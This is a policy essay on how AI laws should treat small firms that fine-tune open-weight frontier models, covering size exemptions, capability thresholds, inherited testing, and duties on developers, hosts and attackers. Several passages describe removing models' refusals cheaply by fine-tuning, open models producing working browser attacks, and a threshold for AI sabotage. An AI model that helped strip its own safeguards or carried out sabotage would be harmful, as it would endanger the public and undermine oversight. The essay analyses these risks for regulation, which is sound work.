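Uncertainty about the rules may be a bigger difficulty for small firms than a lack of money. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized businesses about the AI Act, 30% reported uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, and 12% mentioned a lack of resources. The ten-person firm faces similar uncertainty in California, where it might have to pay a lawyer to find out whether SB 53 covers it, even if it does not. Either a clear exemption or a clear definition would save it that expense.

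Lawmakers can also make a duty cheaper without removing it. Recital 146 of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 146* page, calls quality management "one of the most costly obligations" and lets the very smallest businesses meet it in a simplified way without lowering the level of protection. The Commission later proposed extending this relief to all small and medium-sized firms.

Removing a poorly designed duty for all firms can save more than relief based on size. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the Digital Omnibus for correcting disproportionate burdens on startups and smaller companies. The Commission estimates that simpler paperwork for small mid-caps would save €2.5 million a year in total, or €2,000 per affected company. Replacing a vague duty to train staff in AI, which applied to firms of every size, would save up to €222.75 million. The comparison leaves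 out part of the size-based relief because the Commission did not estimate the savings from simpler quality management for small firms.

Fixed costs may also fall. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* predicts that developers will have to automate compliance because people can't check complex, fast-changing systems quickly enough. A supplier could then build a tool once and sell it to many small firms. Such tools won't necessarily be cheap, but the possibility that they will be is a reason to review any exemption based on cost.

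The cost argument is strong against yearly independent audits like those in the Illinois law, because a team of ten would have to pay for nearly the same expertise as a large laboratory, but it is weak against the short notice that SB 53 requires.

### Risk that comes from the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want the law to single out large developers, but cost is a secondary reason for them. They mainly argue that frontier risk comes from everything a developer does, so rules about individual models will miss much of it.

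Testing a laboratory's released models would not stop a hostile government from stealing a poorly guarded secret, such as a far more efficient way to train models. Nor would it stop a new employee whom the laboratory failed to vet from sabotaging its safety systems. A company might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the people and other software working with the model.

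Models can be dangerous in combination, too. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no secret data about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such data. Testing each model alone might reveal little danger, but somebody with access to both could do serious harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like finance than medicine. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. It regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. In their view, frontier AI products change constantly, and a system with hundreds of millions of users needs continuous monitoring as people find new ways to attack it.

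Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if it aims at models with broad abilities comparable to a person's. They offer the amount as an illustration, and say a law could count only spending on computing or add a condition about the model. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than one based on a model's technical properties, because companies' budgets change more slowly than the technology.

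A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these would work well here because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

Enforcement is also easier when the rules cover few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier and warn that legislators and regulators will be short of time and technical skill. An office with 20 specialists could assign two to each of ten laboratories. If it also had to supervise 1,000 small modifiers, it would have only one specialist for every 50 of them, even if it assigned none to the laboratories.

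Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or offering to customers, whether it called the latest version a new model or an update. But this works only for companies that the rule covers, and the $1 billion threshold excludes the ten-person firm.

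### Companies on the wrong side of the line

A lab must build a model before selling it, so its revenue can lag well behind its capability. Appenzeller says that small groups of doctoral students have raised more than $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that four senior Google researchers were leaving to form Discovery Loop, with seed funding from several investors and computing from Alphabet for at least the first year. If a company like this trained a frontier model before its first sale, SB 53 would put it in the lighter tier.

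The cost argument gives little support to exempting such a laboratory. If euros and dollars are treated as equal, the highest CEPS estimate for a quality management system is about a third of one percent of $100 million. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford when investors pay its bills. Research spending is a better measure, but a $1 billion spending threshold could miss a laboratory that received its computing from an investor, unless the law counted the value of that computing.

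Even a company that grows very fast has some time before SB 53's heavier duties apply, because the law counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. Perault worries about a startup that reached annualised revenue of $500 million after about 15 months with only tens of employees, because SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google, which has more than 100,000. If a company started selling on January 1 and its sales grew steadily to that level and beyond, it would take in about $200 million in its first year and $600 million in its second, so the heavier duties would begin in January of its third year.

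A threshold based on total revenue can also catch businesses that do little AI work. The newsletter Out of Control cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. SB 53 applies only to those that also train a frontier model, which hardly any do. But a bank that trained one would have the full set of duties, even if the project were a small part of its business. Counting only AI revenue, as Anthropic proposed, reduces this problem.

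Out of Control's main criticism of SB 53's exemption for small firms is that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small startup trains it. If legislators fear what the model can do, the developer's revenue should be irrelevant. The newsletter describes the exemption as a compromise to win votes and advises companies to expect it to narrow or disappear. It also warns that companies may limit their growth to stay under the threshold, and that large companies may pay exempt firms to do regulated work. In principle, a large company could pay the ten-person firm to modify a powerful model.

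The newsletter recognises that heavy compliance costs could protect incumbents, which is the practical case for sparing small companies. Its author also thinks SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of every size, so the inconsistency is not a reason to give small firms the heavier duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a partial reply. A company with large revenue usually has more users who depend on its systems, more staff with access to them and more secrets worth stealing, so its size is some indication of risk. This is a reason for giving large developers extra duties on security and internal use. It doesn't explain why a small developer should be free to release an equally capable model without testing whether it can help with biological weapons.

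The choice of firm-size cutoff will matter more as more companies pass the compute threshold. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado says frontier rules impose a "compliance tax" when they reach developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A revenue cutoff would exempt small developers above the compute threshold, whether or not their models were dangerous.

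Exemption can also put a firm at a commercial disadvantage. Nolan reports that some people who work with open-weight models worry that the models' apparent exclusion from the federal review framework will push customers towards closed models that seem to have government approval. An insurer choosing a claims system might prefer a reviewed model to the ten-person firm's unreviewed one, so the firm could lose a sale even though the exemption saved it money on compliance.

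### What these arguments say about modifiers

Appenzeller and Perault did consider companies that modify existing models, and they mention Nous Research, which offers fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models. They say that open models help competition because small developers can enter the market without training a model from scratch. They treat such companies as competitors worth protecting and do not consider whether one might make a model more dangerous.

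On the question of danger, Appenzeller argued in the later conversation that models can't really innovate and mostly return information already online. GLM-5.3's later attacks on Firefox required far more than looking up information. Appenzeller's argument that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk has held up better. A fairly small model can become good at a narrow subject, such as rockets, through fine-tuning. Appenzeller used this argument against compute and cost thresholds, but it also weakens the case for a revenue threshold, because a firm with very little revenue could do that fine-tuning.

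They would address dangerous models by regulating harmful use, and Perault said that small companies should have to obey such laws like everyone else. If a customer used the ten-person firm's model to attack a hospital, the customer would be committing a crime. Whether the firm had also broken the law would depend on whether some law covered the service it sold. Appenzeller gives the example of child sexual abuse images, which are illegal, so almost every image-generation site filters its output. A law against selling tools for cyberattacks might similarly lead a modifier to add filters, and it could apply to firms of every size without regulating anyone's training.

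Many of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons for regulating a company don't apply to small modifiers, which they did not write about specifically. The ten-person firm has no secret method for training frontier models and no unreleased frontier system. Guarding its weights against theft would achieve little because anyone can download a nearly identical model for free. Exempting the firm from rules on trade secrets, insider threats and internal use is therefore easy to defend.

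The remaining risk comes from the product itself, meaning what the modified model can do and which requests it refuses. This makes the firm look more like a drug manufacturer than a bank, at least if it publishes the modified weights and does no further work on them. If it runs the model for customers, it also has to maintain filters and watch for misuse, which are continuing activities like a bank's. Even then, the comparison with finance gives only limited support for a complete exemption, because financial regulation often adjusts a company's duties to its size rather than removing them.

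Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if models well behind the frontier became able to help many people build biological weapons, rules for large developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the other models. Restrictions on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

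They said in July 2025 that this might happen. Open-weight models now match the cyber abilities of leading closed models within months, so part of it has already happened for cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a separate set of rules for companies behind the frontier, provided the risky ones are few enough to supervise. That condition is hard to meet when a modifier can start with a free download and $1,000 of computing.

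## The case for judging the model whoever holds it

The argument for checking powerful models regardless of who sells them is short:

1. Some severe harms depend on what a model can do and on whether any safeguard stops it.
2. A small firm can get hold of such a model and offer it to the public.
3. When regulators test a large company's model, they do it to prevent those harms, and the company's size is beside the point.

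If all of this is true, being small should not exempt a firm from the check, though it may justify helping the firm pay for it.

A small firm can hold such a model, since GLM-5.3 is free to download and can build working attacks on a web browser. It is less certain that the model will lead to harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are and how well society has prepared.

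Having few customers can lower the risk of misuse, but only if the firm knows who they are and keeps its modified weights private. If one user in a million wanted to attack a hospital, a service with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a firm with 200 customers would almost certainly have none. But attackers don't choose a service at random. They have a reason to seek out the small firm's model if it has stopped refusing harmful requests, and if the firm publishes the weights, it can't know who uses them.

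### Amodei's call for testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for judging models by capability in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed a ban, partly because would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

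Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails are very difficult to add, use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he wanted tests to settle the matter. Many technology companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, and he disputed its claim that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears it could help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to put in place.

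It isn't clear what this means for the ten-person firm. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would test the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, "such as those from startups and academia". When startups had to train their own models, those models were usually less capable. But a startup that fine-tunes K3.1 Pro has one of the most capable models anyone can download. If capability decides which models are tested, the firm's model needs a test, and the remark about startups is out of date.

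Anthropic's own proposal for legislation would exempt the firm. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published a month before Amodei's statement, Anthropic (2026) kept a condition on revenue or research spending. It added that dangerous models may come to need less computation to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense. The framework also calls on regulators to hold all equally capable covered models to the same standards, but only companies above the financial thresholds have covered models. Anthropic describes the framework as advice for the near term, so Amodei may have been stating a longer-term goal. But Anthropic has made its size exemption more generous over time. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff only a fifth as high.

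Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free open-weight models. A testing requirement would add little to Anthropic's costs, because it already runs such tests, but it could add a good deal to those of a company that gives its models away. Amodei denied that the aim was to protect the business. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, saw business interests behind a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and one lawyer Hashim cites expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). After the criticism, an Anthropic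 official said the company would revise part of the draft.

These complaints are mostly that Anthropic would be too lenient with large laboratories, including itself. They are a good reason to read Anthropic's detailed proposals sceptically, but they don't weaken the argument for testing a small firm's model, because that argument doesn't rely on anything Anthropic has said.

### How a capability threshold works

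A regulator who wants to use a capability threshold has to start with a harm and decide how much risk of it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call this limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of the harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, the limit might be the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

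Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold, which is easier to test. The regulator traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and looks for the ability that would push the risk over the limit. If criminals could already manage every stage of an attack on a hospital except writing the program that exploits a flaw, the regulator would test whether the model can write such programs. Koessler and colleagues warn that AI companies mostly consider whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglect how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

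The next choice is which tests to use. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rank three indicators of capability from the cheapest and crudest to the most expensive and accurate: training computation, scores on ordinary benchmarks, and tests of dangerous abilities. Koessler and colleagues would use training computation as a first filter, so that only models trained with a large amount of it undergo the more expensive tests. When a team modifies an existing model, this filter works only if it counts the original developer's computation.

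Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the test reveals little about whether it could. Testers can use a version without refusals, give it software tools and let it make many attempts. They can also fine-tune an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with one of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more computing time per question, so a tester with a small budget may underestimate it.

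Somebody must also decide which result is too high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic describes what it thinks a frontier developer should be able to show once a model crosses it.

| Subject | Threshold | What the developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights |
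| New chemical and biological weapons | The model significantly helps attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19 | The same, to a higher standard, for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage | People rely heavily on the model and give it wide access, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The model will not carry out such sabotage |
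| Automated research | The model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one | No users or insiders are significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

None of the four is about cyberattacks, although they are one of the main risks in Anthropic's June framework. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The ten-person firm could not find out what that level is. Even for the closed models it covers, the resulting framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating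 companies will see the framework's details.

Outsiders also can't check a classified threshold, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists outside checking among the aims for revising SB 53. A public capability threshold would better meet that aim, but an original developer can't be sure whether its model will cross the threshold until it has trained the model. The ten-person firm starts with a model that already exists, so if somebody has tested K3.1 Pro and published the results, the firm can look them up before it spends its $1,000.

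The last step is to attach duties to the result. Anthropic's measures for the first threshold include filters, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and regular attempts to defeat the safeguards. These could work for a modifier that runs its model on its own servers. A footnote in the policy also recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden", which leaves open whether testing a small firm's near-frontier model counts as unnecessary.

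### When the tests give no clear answer

Anthropic has used capability thresholds since September 2023 and has had trouble applying them. When it revised its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that they had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

Anthropic had the most trouble assessing biological risk. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

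Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. Whether a small firm could do the same depends on what the safeguards are. A firm wrongly placed above the threshold would lose some money and annoy a few customers if it had to run an unnecessary filter, but it could go out of business if it had to withdraw its product. An uncertain test is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring a filter but a poor one for banning a product.

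LawAI has a more general reply to complaints about ambiguity. Most characteristics that laws regulate vary continuously and rarely have a natural cutoff, but governments set thresholds anyway. LawAI also expects that lawmakers will have to update AI thresholds as the technology changes. This is a good answer to the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement. A speed limit of 50 is arbitrary too, but the police can measure a car's speed, and nobody can yet measure nearly as well how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

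Cyber abilities are easier to test than biological ones because an attack on a copy of a program either works or fails. Epoch AI's result for GLM-5.3, with working attacks on six Firefox releases, is much harder to dispute than a score on a biology quiz. A regulator could therefore set a cyber threshold sooner than a biological one, but it would still need agreed tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules specified the measurement methods and threshold definitions in far less detail than the proposal to override state laws.

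### An incentive not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a threshold triggered by dangerous findings gives developers a reason not to look for them. If the ten-person firm tests its model, it pays for the test whatever the result, and it takes on legal duties if it finds a dangerous ability. Its cheapest option is to skip the test, which leaves it honestly unaware of any danger. This incentive would be especially harmful at large laboratories, because the public relies on them for much of what it knows about dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to produce such knowledge, so a law that discouraged testing would defeat that purpose.

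A law can avoid most of this problem by making the duty to test independent of the test's result. That duty would depend on something the firm can't change by choosing not to test, such as the original model's training computation or its score on a public index. The result would then decide only which further duties apply. Koessler and colleagues' sequence has this structure, with computation as a filter and capability as the main trigger.

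Some of the incentive would remain, because a firm that must test can still test badly. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to produce artificially low risk estimates if a high one would stop a release. In its June framework, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient evaluator.

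Open weights also weaken the objection, because outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, as SaferAI and Epoch AI both did with Z.ai's models. If the ten-person firm publishes its modified weights, a regulator can test them whether or not the firm has. If the firm only sells access, outsiders can still send requests to the model, but the firm's filters may hide what it can do, so a regulator would need the right to test the model without the filters.

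Ball and Ramakrishnan concede in a note that a capability trigger might be reasonable if lawmakers write it cautiously. The rule they describe would cover any developer whose model clearly exhibits certain highly dangerous capabilities, with no exception for small developers. A model that builds working attacks on current software seems a plausible candidate.

### How much a test result moves after fine-tuning

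A regulator who judges models by their test results needs those results to be repeatable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much safety scores vary for reasons that should hardly matter. They fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta with about one billion parameters and one from Mistral with about seven billion, on two collections of ordinary instructions and answers that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and saved the model at five points in each run. With some further runs, this produced 150 versions.

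The researchers then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. A separate model judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfilled. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models and with both collections. In the most extreme case, Meta's model scored 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed, after the same amount of training on the same data.

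On 440 requests, that is a difference of about 40 answers. If a law set the limit at 0.80, two firms could use the same fine-tuning procedure and only one would pass. Even a single model's score varied when the team repeated the test, because a model's output is partly random. Fraser and colleagues recommend running the test several times and reporting the range of scores. A regulator could average several runs and treat scores close to the limit as uncertain.

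The experiment measured the models' willingness to answer, not their ability. Some answers that counted as fulfilled were harmless, such as a bland sentence about the economy that one model produced when the researchers requested insults for a family dinner. Both models were also far smaller than K3.1 Pro, and larger ones may be more consistent. The results are a reason for caution about refusal tests, but they do not show that a model's skill at writing attacks would vary as much from one training run to the next.

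This affects how much of the original developer's testing a modifier can reuse. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a released model does not carry over to modified versions, because anyone can strip the safeguards for a few hundred dollars. They are right about tests of safeguards. But if testers measured the original model's ability with its refusals already removed, the result still applies when a modifier only weakens the refusals, though not when the modifier teaches the model a new dangerous skill.

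### Who would pay, and for how much testing

Under Koessler and colleagues' filter, the ten-person firm's model would have to go through the expensive tests, which the firm may be unable to afford. The computing for some of these tests is cheap. At Epoch AI's figure of about $1,000 per attack, repeating the six Firefox attacks would cost $6,000, or 0.2% of the firm's revenue. The firm would also need someone who can run and interpret the tests, which could easily cost more than the computing. Ten people could not run a laboratory trial in biology.

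Public testing would remove much of this expense. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. In its framework, Anthropic suggests funding independent evaluators with public money or a common industry fund, and hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the work. Lawmakers could extend either plan to include free testing of small firms' models.

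Free tests might attract more firms than the testers could handle. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. If 1,000 modifiers were in the queue, many would probably release their models untested. OpenAI wants to limit the evaluations to the most capable systems and to set thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. That would keep the queue short only if most modified models did not need a new evaluation.

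Modifiers could therefore reuse the original model's test results. If 1,000 firms built on ten open-weight models, public testers would need to run ten full evaluations, plus extra ones for firms that had changed something important. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's framework, large developers would publish a new system card, a document on a model's tests and risks, when a model is materially more capable than their earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The table adapts this rule to a small modifier.

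| What the firm's training did | Does the original ability test still hold? | What the firm would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the style or subject and left refusals intact | Yes | Name the original model and report a short refusal test |
| Weakened the refusals | Yes, if testers had already removed them | Restore them or add filters |
| Taught a dangerous skill | No | Submit the model for a new public test |

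Fraser and colleagues found that even ordinary training data weakened refusals, so a firm can't tell which row applies from its intentions alone. Every modifier would have to run the short refusal test before and after training. This requirement is modest, since running a few hundred questions takes little compute, even five times over.

The duties in this table depend on what the firm changed. Congress is considering a bill whose requirements would instead vary with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A law could combine the two approaches by basing the required tests on the model and using the firm's size to determine who pays for them.

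Toh and Jain would also grade access to models, in three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities, and anybody could download them. Models for research and development would be more capable, and users of the stronger ones might have to register and prove their identity. Only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and nobody could publish their weights. Four things determine a model's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious mistakes would be in its field, and its intended use and safety record. Each gets a score from 1 to 3, and the highest score is the model's tier.

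Under this formula, an insurance tool that the ten-person firm built on K3.1 Pro would probably belong in the top tier. Sorting claims might score only 1 or 2 for consequence, but a near-frontier model would score 3 for capability, and a harmless purpose can't lower the result. The firm would have to apply for supervised access to a model that anyone has been able to download since November 4. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish them anyway. They expect their system to make this rarer and more costly. That may help with future models, but it can't withdraw the copies of K3.1 Pro that people already have.

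Inheritance suits the firm's present situation better. Suppose public testers have already measured K3.1 Pro's abilities with its refusals removed. The firm fine-tunes the model on insurance claims, and its refusal score gets worse. The firm adds a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, which should rarely interfere with an insurer's work, and publishes a short notice naming the original model and giving both scores. It doesn't need a new ability test or a laboratory.

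If the firm builds its product for security consultants, it might train the model on examples of attacks. Moonshot says it cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, so this training could restore a skill that was weak in the original tests. The firm would have to submit the modified model for a new cyber test. If the result was above the threshold, the firm could check that each customer is a real security company and keep records of how they use the model. Those measures work only while the firm runs the model itself. If it publishes the modified weights, anyone can use them without the filter or the customer checks, so only a duty not to publish is likely to make much difference.

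## The case for placing duties elsewhere than on modifiers

Size thresholds and capability thresholds both determine which modifiers must test their models or add safeguards. Some people would put most of these duties on someone else, because a modifier who intends harm will ignore them. Some would choose the original developer, and others would choose the companies that host models or the person who commits the harm. Others would rather make hospitals, software and other targets harder to attack.

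The number of modifiers is a practical reason to place duties elsewhere. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that there are thousands, ranging from individuals to multinational companies, and that the number is rising. The number of organisations using one Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to about 18,000 during 2023.

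### The open-weights letter

The best-known defence of open models is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 24 that Amodei disputed. Its signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They also expect open weights to increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

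The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer can't control its weights after release, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. They ask the government for more computing power for startups and researchers and for shared tools to evaluate models, and they ask it to avoid "premature restrictions". They propose no new duty for original developers, hosts or modifiers.

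If modified versions are hard to trace, regulators will struggle to enforce rules against the people who make them, and police will struggle to find out whose model a criminal used. The difficulty of tracing is therefore at least as strong a reason to act before release as it is to leave modifiers alone.

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 names by the following Tuesday, still without Amazon or Anthropic. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Many of the newer signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, run open models for customers. Another, Nous Research,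 modifies them.

Commercial interest only partly explains who supports the letter. Axios points out that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while free models put pressure on the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. OpenAI signed the letter despite that pressure.

### Duties on the original developer

The Tech Policy Press essay *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the signatories that banning open models is a terrible idea, but opposes exempting them from risk-reduction rules. It would require the company that develops a model to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

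The economic argument for placing duties elsewhere than on modifiers is that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, use this argument to defend duties on original developers under EU law, because one company can act at the source instead of a thousand acting separately. The original developer also knows what went into the training data, which a ten-person firm fine-tuning the model does not. Before release, the developer can test the model with its refusals removed, take out dangerous material, or decide not to publish the weights.

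Williams and colleagues expect rules on original developers to be necessary but doubt they will be enough. No developer can predict every modification, and the developer of an open model has little control over what people do with it. A developer held responsible for every modification might also restrict harmless ones. A later section covers the technical question of how much protection can survive fine-tuning.

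Timing also limits this approach. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release. If a tester finds a dangerous ability in K3.1 Pro next month, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. A new duty before release would therefore help only with later models.

Many of the developers are also outside the reach of American and European lawmakers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. California could impose a duty on Moonshot but would have trouble enforcing it against a company with no need to do business there. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models. That would give the ten-person firm a safer model to fine-tune, though an attacker could still choose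 a less safe one.

China might impose duties itself. President Xi Jinping called in July for more open-source AI, and some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi also asked in the same speech for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

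### Duties on hosts

A host may be a site that distributes weights, such as Hugging Face, or a company that runs a model on its own chips and sells access. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. They have their customers' account and payment details, and a firm that runs the model can filter requests. These firms are also far less numerous than modifiers, and few small teams can run a model as large as K3.1 Pro without renting chips.

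Hacker and Holweg would extend duties like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, to companies that host AI models. A host might have to moderate some content, publish reports and give people a way to flag a dangerous model. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied a similar idea to Google in 2013, when it held that the company had to act once it knew that its automatically generated search suggestions were defaming someone. The same reasoning could apply to a host that ignored a warning about a model built for cyberattacks.

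Checking models before anyone complains is harder. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and more than two million public ones by the end of 2025. Spending ten minutes on each of two million models would take about 330,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work for one person. A host would have to automate most of the checks, or check only models derived from the most capable ones.

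Anonymous uploads are another weakness. A user whose account the host has closed can open a new one or share files elsewhere. With LoRA, the user can share just the added parameters instead of the whole model. If these amount to a third of one percent of the original, as in the example near the start, the file for a three-terabyte model is about ten gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. People could share it privately and combine it with the original weights, which the host would have no reason to delete.

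Someone who runs the model on their own machines has no host. Running K3.1 Pro this way is impractical for most people, but free programs already run smaller models on home computers.

Duties on hosts can also fall on modifiers. The ten-person firm sells access to its model, so it is a host as well as a modifier. A law that required every host to filter requests or check customers would apply to the firm unless it exempted small hosts, so lawmakers would again have to decide whether size should matter.

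### Punishing the person who does harm

Prosecuting a customer who uses a model to attack a hospital leaves honest developers, hosts and modifiers alone, and no firm has to pay for tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

Criminal law can also apply to a modifier who prepares a tool for a crime. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill with an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such an offence depends on the model's purpose, so it can apply whatever the modifier's revenue or computing power. Hacker and Holweg would go further and allow criminal liability for anyone in the supply chain whose system was used in a serious crime, if they had breached a duty important enough for criminal law to protect.

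Punishment comes only after the harm, and only if investigators can find the culprit. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modifiers causing concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. If so, many prosecutions and lawsuits would face the same obstacle. Alternatively, modifiers may have caused little harm by early 2025, when the available models were much weaker. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

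Civil liability also works less well when a firm can't pay for the damage. If an attack through the ten-person firm's model caused $1 billion in damage, the bill would exceed 300 years of the firm's revenue and bankrupt it. The threat of a lawsuit can't make such a firm take the full cost of a catastrophe into account, though it may still make the firm careful about ordinary harms.

### Strengthening society's defences

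Better defences work whoever the attacker is. A hospital that has fixed a flaw in its software is safe from attacks that exploit it, whether the attacker's model came from a criminal group, a careless startup or a foreign government.

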